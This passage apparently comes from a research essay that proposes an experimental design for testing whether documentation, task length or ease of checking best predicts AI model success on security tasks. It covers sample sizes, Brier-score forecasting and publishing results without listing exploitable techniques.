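A convincing test needs tasks that separate the three predictors. Researchers could write private tasks in eight groups, covering every combination of well or thinly documented, short or long, and easy or hard to check. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point effect of documentation would take about 390 tasks at each level, or roughly 100 per group and 800 in total. The same tasks would also test the effects of length and ease of checking. Detecting only effects of 20 points or more would take about 190 tasks in total.

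Short tasks in the well-documented group should take people as long as short tasks in the thinly documented group, and the same should be true of long tasks. But the previous calculations showed that how long people normally take already depends on documentation, so the researchers should time experts who have not used the technique before and have no access to published guides. But if half the tasks took an hour and half took eight, timing three experts on each would take 10,800 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

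The researchers could measure density by searching an open training corpus, then test models trained on it. They should count working code separately from explanations and exclude news stories that only mention a technique. They could then test the leading closed models on the same tasks, using the open corpus as an approximate guide to what those models were trained on. None of the models should have web access. Experts who don't know which group a task belongs to should grade the tasks that a program can't score.

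Supporters of each explanation should then publish a probability of success for every group before a new model is tested. A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = average of (forecast probability − result)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. If two forecasts put a model's chance of completing a task at 70 percent and 30 percent, and the model succeeds, they score 0.09 and 0.49. Repeating this for several new models would show whether an explanation predicts change or only describes known models.

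*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is a small example of this discipline. It studied a very simple ability, continuing patterns that had appeared earlier in a text. The researchers publicly registered their predictions before collecting the data and reported the ones that failed. They also made 18 control runs in which they removed training data or changed the model so that the ability could not appear. Their method raised no false alarms in these runs, but with only 18, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. A security version could train small models with the documents on one broad category removed, then check whether each explanation correctly predicted the resulting loss of ability.

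The researchers should publish results grouped by level of documentation rather than by technique. This would be enough to test the hypothesis without giving attackers a list of poorly documented techniques that models handle well.
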